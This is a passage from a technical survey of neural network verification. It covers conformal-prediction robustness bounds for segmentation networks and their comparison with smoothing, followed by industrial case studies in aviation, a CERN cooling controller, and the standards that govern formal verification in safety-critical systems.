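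The share of inputs that stay within the limit is the *coverage*. It depends on the sample, so the method also states a *confidence* that the coverage is high enough. In this example, coverage falls below 99.9% only if at most one of the 8,000 points landed among the worst 0.1% of inputs, where eight would be expected. The probability of that is

0.999^8000 + 8000 × 0.001 × 0.999^7999 ≈ 0.003,

which gives a confidence of 99.7%.

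A segmentation network has far more outputs. For a street scene of 720 by 960 pixels with 12 classes, it produces 8,294,400 scores. Bounding each one separately would be almost useless, because the small chances of error would add up over millions of scores. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, therefore reduce each run to a single number:

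1. Run the network on a first set of altered images, and record each output's average and its largest deviation from that average.
2. Run it on a second, independent set. For each image, divide every output's deviation by the largest one recorded in step 1, and keep the highest ratio.
3. Sort these ratios and choose one near the top. Multiplying it by the recorded deviations gives a box that contains all the outputs at once, with the stated coverage and confidence.

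With 200,000 images in the second set and the third-highest ratio, coverage is at least 99.99% with confidence above 99.9999%. On a test network with 60 hidden layers, 13 of a million new samples fell outside the box, well below the 100 that this coverage allows.

The box is often too wide because it doesn't account for how outputs vary together. The NeurIPS method therefore trains a small network or linear model to approximate the large one, computes the small model's reachable set, and uses conformal prediction only to bound the difference between the two models. Adding this bound to the small model's set gives a probabilistic reachable set for the original network. If a pixel's predicted class scores highest throughout this set, the method labels the pixel robust.

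The small model could not cope when many pixels changed. In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues replaced it with the smallest convex set containing a few thousand sampled outputs, after compressing those outputs to fewer dimensions. They report these results, all with a confidence of 99.7%:

| Images | Parameters | Image size | Samples for calibration | Coverage | Average time |
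|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 1024 × 2048 | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The Cityscapes result used the plain box. On the other three networks, α-β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on the same machine, so conformal prediction worked on networks and image sizes that these verifiers could not handle.

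### Random changes and deliberate ones

Hashemi and colleagues compared their method with two smoothing methods on Cityscapes. The table shows the share of pixels that each method could *not* certify:

| Euclidean radius | SegCertify (smoothing) | AdaptiveCertify (smoothing) | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

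Conformal prediction appears hundreds of times better than smoothing at the largest radius, but Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods give different guarantees. Smoothing covers every change within the radius for the smoothed network, while conformal prediction covers most changes sampled uniformly within that radius for the original network.

The gap between worst-case and random disturbances grows with the number of inputs. If a score is a linear function of n inputs, the worst change of a given length moves it about √n times as far as a typical random change of the same length. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million input values, so the ratio is about 2,500. This probably explains why the conformal figures hardly rise when the radius grows fivefold. Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits had already shown this gap. Coverage of 99.9% is therefore good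 evidence about random disturbances like those sampled, but almost no evidence about disturbances chosen by an attacker.

### When deployment differs from calibration

Conformal guarantees require new data to be *exchangeable* with the calibration data, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from one source meet this condition, but images from a new city or season may not. Zargarbashi and colleagues also warn against calibrating on the images used to train the classifier.

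Suppose a certificate allows 5% false approvals, and 2% of the calibration images show night scenes. The certificate could be wrong on every night scene and still meet its limit. If the car then does half its driving at night, the error rate could reach 50%, and the calculation would not reveal the change. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold separately for any class or subgroup.

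Hashemi and colleagues' guarantee applies to one image at a time, so a new city doesn't invalidate it if the engineer repeats the sampling for each new image. It fails when the changes to that image follow a different distribution from the one sampled, for instance when a real shadow darkens neighboring pixels together but the sampling varied each pixel independently. Robust conformal methods can allow for any distribution within a stated distance of the original, but their bounds are wider. Hashemi and colleagues leave these methods for future work, and an engineer using them would still have to know how far real conditions could drift from the sampled distribution.

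Smoothing does not require this assumption about where images come from. A radius calculated for a foggy image is as valid as one for a clear image, but g may consistently misclassify objects hidden by the fog.

### Whether to call it verification

NNV and its Python successor n2v now offer conformal analysis alongside exact and approximate star sets. NNV's developers say in Ladner and colleagues' competition report that conformal analysis scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition has no separate category for probabilistic results.

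Researchers disagree about what to call these statistical methods. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define formal verification as establishing that a property holds for all inputs in the set, and call measuring the proportion of inputs that satisfy it "quantitative verification". Hashemi and colleagues call their method "probabilistic verification" and describe its guarantees as provable. But the developer of SobolBox, which also relies on sampling, calls the tool's "holds" answers unsound. ANITI's 2026 slides describe smoothing as the only way to ensure robust pixel labels on large segmentation networks, although the conformal results had appeared the year before.

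Hashemi and colleagues are right that the coverage theorem is a proof, but it proves only how often a property holds. A tool that relies on it to report "holds" for a property about every input is unsound, even if all its answers happen to be correct. Smoothing comes closer to verifying such a property, because its guarantee covers every change to an input within the radius, with only a small, stated chance of sampling error.

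When failures are random, their frequency may be what an engineer needs to know, but 99.9% coverage is a weak guarantee. If one frame in a thousand fell outside the bounds, a camera recording 30 frames per second would produce such a frame about every 33 seconds. Aviation's failure-rate targets are far stricter, and showing a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about 8 billion runs of the network.

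## Use in aviation and in standards for safety-critical systems

Aircraft makers and their suppliers have tried verifying networks they built themselves. The clearest results come from a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last and doesn't use camera images.

### Remaining useful life at Collins Aerospace

An airline that knows the *remaining useful life* of a bearing or a pump can replace the part when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, trained three convolutional networks to estimate this from a window of successive sensor readings. The networks differ in number of filters and input size. They contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, so exact verification methods apply.

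Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, proposed the estimator as a test problem for verifiers. The competition version has three kinds of property, as Ladner and colleagues describe:

| Property | What may vary | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 readings in one recorded window, by 5% to 40% | the estimate stays close to the original one |
| Monotonicity | readings in one recorded window, shifted by 5% to 20% | the estimate moves only in the expected direction |
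| If-then | readings within stated ranges | the estimate lies in an expected range |

Engineers can write these properties because the inputs have physical meaning. For instance, they know that stronger vibration should not lengthen a bearing's life.

Monotonicity normally compares two runs of a network, but fixing one of them turns it into a property of a single run. If the network estimates 100 hours for a recorded window, the verifier has to prove that the estimate is at most 100 hours for every permitted shift toward more wear. This is weaker than full monotonicity. A network that estimated 80 hours after a 10% shift and 95 hours after a 20% shift would pass, although its estimate rises as wear increases.

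In 2026 seven tools (α-β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v and nnenum) each solved all 62 instances, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. So the tools are no longer the obstacle to verifying networks of this kind. The networks violated more than a quarter of the properties, but the totals don't show which kinds of properties failed or whether an engineer would consider the failures serious.

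The robustness and monotonicity proofs also cover only inputs near recorded windows. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced requirements on all inputs with local properties at points in the test data. They combined a bounding method with a search for counterexamples by simulation. They did not assess how well the local properties represent the original requirements, leaving that for later work.

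### What the European regulator concluded

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins studied the same application in a project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance") and published their report in April 2023. According to EASA, formal methods can help to show that a learned model is stable, robust and consistent with its intended behavior. These are among the objectives in EASA's guidance for machine learning at levels 1 and 2, which cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. The project also used formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to assess the quality of the data.

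This is a regulator's view that a proof can count as evidence, which matters more to a manufacturer than another competition result. But its scope is modest. Maintenance staff use the estimator's output on the ground, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight. The report does not recommend a particular method or tool, and EASA concluded that the tools still needed to scale better and apply more widely. Collins co-wrote the report and supplied the network.

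ForMuLA's results also feed into MLEAP, a European Union Horizon Europe research project that EASA launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA lists three test cases: transcription of air traffic control speech, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, and camera-based inspection of aircraft for maintenance.

### Two image classifiers from aircraft makers

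Boeing's image classifier shows how much harder cameras make the problem. It sorts objects that an aircraft approaches into vehicles, people and "novel objects", a category for anything unlike its training images. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, checked its local robustness with Venus, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. The classifier takes color images of 255 by 255 pixels and has about 100,000 neurons. At first Venus ran out of memory or time just setting up the problem, so they rewrote the encoding to exploit the fact that each convolutional neuron depends on only a small part of the previous layer. They then tested 20 correctly classified images, with a limit of two hours each:

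| Radius | Proved robust | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, one brightness step is about 0.004, so every proof covers changes of about a quarter of a step or less. Pixel values in an ordinary image file move in whole steps, so unless the system resizes or otherwise processes the image first, each proof covers no other image that the camera could have recorded. The counterexamples at 0.01, or two and a half steps, are more informative. One of them made the network report a vehicle as a novel object.

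The same researchers also verified a landing assistant that has no camera. It takes the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle, and rejects the landing if the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 0.75. Venus does not support the network's final sigmoid, which produces this probability, so they applied the inverse sigmoid to the threshold and got an equivalent limit of ln 3, about 1.1, on the sigmoid's input. Every query took less than a second, whereas the easiest proofs for the image classifier took 42 minutes on average.

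*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller classifier, supplied by Airbus, for objects seen while an aircraft taxis. Airbus recorded video on 400 flights and cut out images centered on single objects. The network shrinks each image to 32 by 32 gray pixels and decides whether it shows an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies 85.3% of the test images correctly.

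They used Marabou to check how the network responds to three kinds of change. Noise can alter each pixel independently by up to ε. The other two depend on a single number each:

brightness: each pixel x becomes x + b

contrast: each pixel x becomes μ + c(x − μ), where μ is a fixed average brightness

They added each of these two changes as an extra layer at the front of the network, as the tool VeriS does with blur. Brightness and noise can also vary together.

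The answers to many queries follow from the answers to others. If a brightness shift of up to 0.1 can change the network's classification, so can one of up to 0.2, and if the network is robust at 0.2, it is robust at 0.1. Elboher and colleagues used these implications to avoid about 60% of the queries. The rest still required a lot of computation, with time limits of more than six hours per query and 80 hours per image. For noise and brightness, the analysis finished on 1,097 of the 1,145 correctly classified images.

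Elboher and colleagues found the network much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, which they considered somewhat reassuring because outdoor lighting is hard to predict. Every brightness shift of up to 0.1 is also a permitted noise pattern at a radius of 0.1, so a network that is robust to all such noise must also be robust to the shift. At equal radii, the network therefore could not have been more sensitive to brightness than to noise, and only the size of the gap between the two is informative about this network.

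The proofs also don't cover the earlier steps of perception. Something else must detect an object and crop the frame correctly around it, and an object that it misses never reaches the verified classifier.

### Landing by camera

A camera-based landing system can replace satellite navigation or radio guidance when they fail. In a common design, a neural network finds the corners of the runway in the image, and a geometric program calculates the aircraft's position from them. A property worth verifying has to cover both parts, because a small error in locating a corner can become a large error in position.

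Theau and Ducoffe examined such a chain at Airbus and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026). The network was a version of the object detector YOLOv8. They varied the contrast and rolled the camera by up to 30 degrees, searching for cases in which the estimated position was wrong by more than 1,000 meters. That limit can find gross failures but is far too loose for an actual landing. The median error on unaltered images was already about 200 meters.

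Their search is a test, but a similar search could prove a bound on the worst error if engineers knew how fast the error can change. Suppose the position error can never change by more than 20 meters per degree of roll. If an engineer ran the system at every second degree, every angle would lie within one degree of a tested one, so the true worst error could exceed the largest measured error by at most 20 meters. The maximum rate of change is called a *Lipschitz constant*, and nobody knows it for the landing system. Theau and Ducoffe show only that one exists if the system keeps selecting the same detected runway and the corners never fall into a degenerate arrangement.

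Theau and Ducoffe's algorithm works without the constant. It repeatedly divides the range of disturbances and concentrates on the regions that could contain the worst case for some value of the constant. Within ten rounds it narrowed the search by more than 80%, and it found failures beyond the limit. Attacks that follow the network's gradients did worse than random sampling. Without a known constant, however, the algorithm cannot prove at any given moment that the regions it has set aside are safe. They present the search as a step to take before formal verification.

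Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) applied formal verification to landing in *NNLander-VeriF*. They joined a mathematical model of the camera to the controller's network, which turns questions about the aircraft's position into ordinary verification queries. The result depends on how well the model matches a real camera, as with the taxiing controller that is given generated runway images. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), which Airbus's A³ unit supported, instead uses estimates of the network's uncertainty and checks during the flight.

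### A cooling tower at CERN

The particle physics laboratory CERN has tried verification on a neural network controller for one of the cooling towers that serve its largest accelerator. The network learned to imitate the original controller, which chose each action by solving an optimization problem. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and explains one of the properties checked, which is whether the network can ever choose a fan speed in a given range.

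This question reverses the verifier's usual role. The engineer labels every speed *outside* the range as safe and asks for a proof that the network always chooses a safe speed. A proof would reveal a defect, since the network could never use the speeds inside the range. The desired result is a counterexample, an input for which the network chooses one of those speeds. A counterexample doesn't show that the network chooses the speed at the right time, and the property covers a single decision, not how the temperature develops afterwards.

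Fink and colleagues found that agreeing on the property to verify was a large part of the work. A safety engineer states a requirement, such as "the temperature must never exceed 60°C". A control engineer makes it precise, and a formal methods specialist translates it for the tool. They use different vocabularies and often have to go through these steps several times.

### How far the cases reach

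In these studies, the researchers chose which network to verify and which properties to check, and most of them work for the company or laboratory that built the system. A company has little reason to publish an attempt that failed, so the published cases can't show how often verification succeeds in industry. *LARD 2.0* (2026) points out that landing studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, so outsiders would struggle to repeat much of the vision work.

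None of the studies proves that a whole aircraft function is safe. Kouvaros and colleagues name scale as the biggest obstacle and expect the problem to grow when engineers analyze a complete system. None of the vision studies concerns a product in service. Elboher and colleagues state that Airbus will not use the tested networks unchanged in its products, although the analysis is helping it develop more robust ones. Manufacturers may have verified deployed perception networks without publishing the results.

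### What the rules ask for

Aviation already accepts proofs about ordinary software under DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes DO-178C's warning that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Yet it also observes that assurance of a neural network often comes down to its results on held-out test data, because nobody can trace its learned behavior back to written requirements.

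Newer standards and guidance allow the use of proofs about neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, gives a methodology for using formal methods to assess robustness. Fink and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, recommends formal verification for high-risk systems. Guidance from the University of York lets developers choose between testing and a formal approach.

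| Document | Subject | Position on formal verification of networks |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | machine learning in aviation | permits it as a way to meet some objectives |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | robustness of neural networks | explains how to use it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | recommends it for high-risk systems |
| ISO/IEC 5469 | AI and functional safety | recommends it for high-risk systems |
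| University of York guidance | learned components in any industry | permits it as an alternative to testing |
| IEC 61511 | safety systems in the process industry | does not consider neural networks |

According to these accounts, none of the documents requires formal verification. A manufacturer can therefore seek approval with other evidence if its perception network is too large to verify or if nobody can write the network's requirements as formal properties. Elboher and colleagues report that EASA considers formal verification a likely means of compliance but finds current techniques limited in scale and in the properties they can express.

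The aviation rules are still changing. EASA's concept paper is guidance, and its rulemaking task on AI, RMT.0742, is meant to turn that guidance into formal rules. The agency opened a first proposal for consultation in November 2025. It expects the findings of MLEAP to support this task and its work with EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment. EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, have been developing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for the process of building and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. How useful a proof about a network is to a manufacturer will depend largely on which of the manufacturer's tests, if any, a regulator lets it replace.
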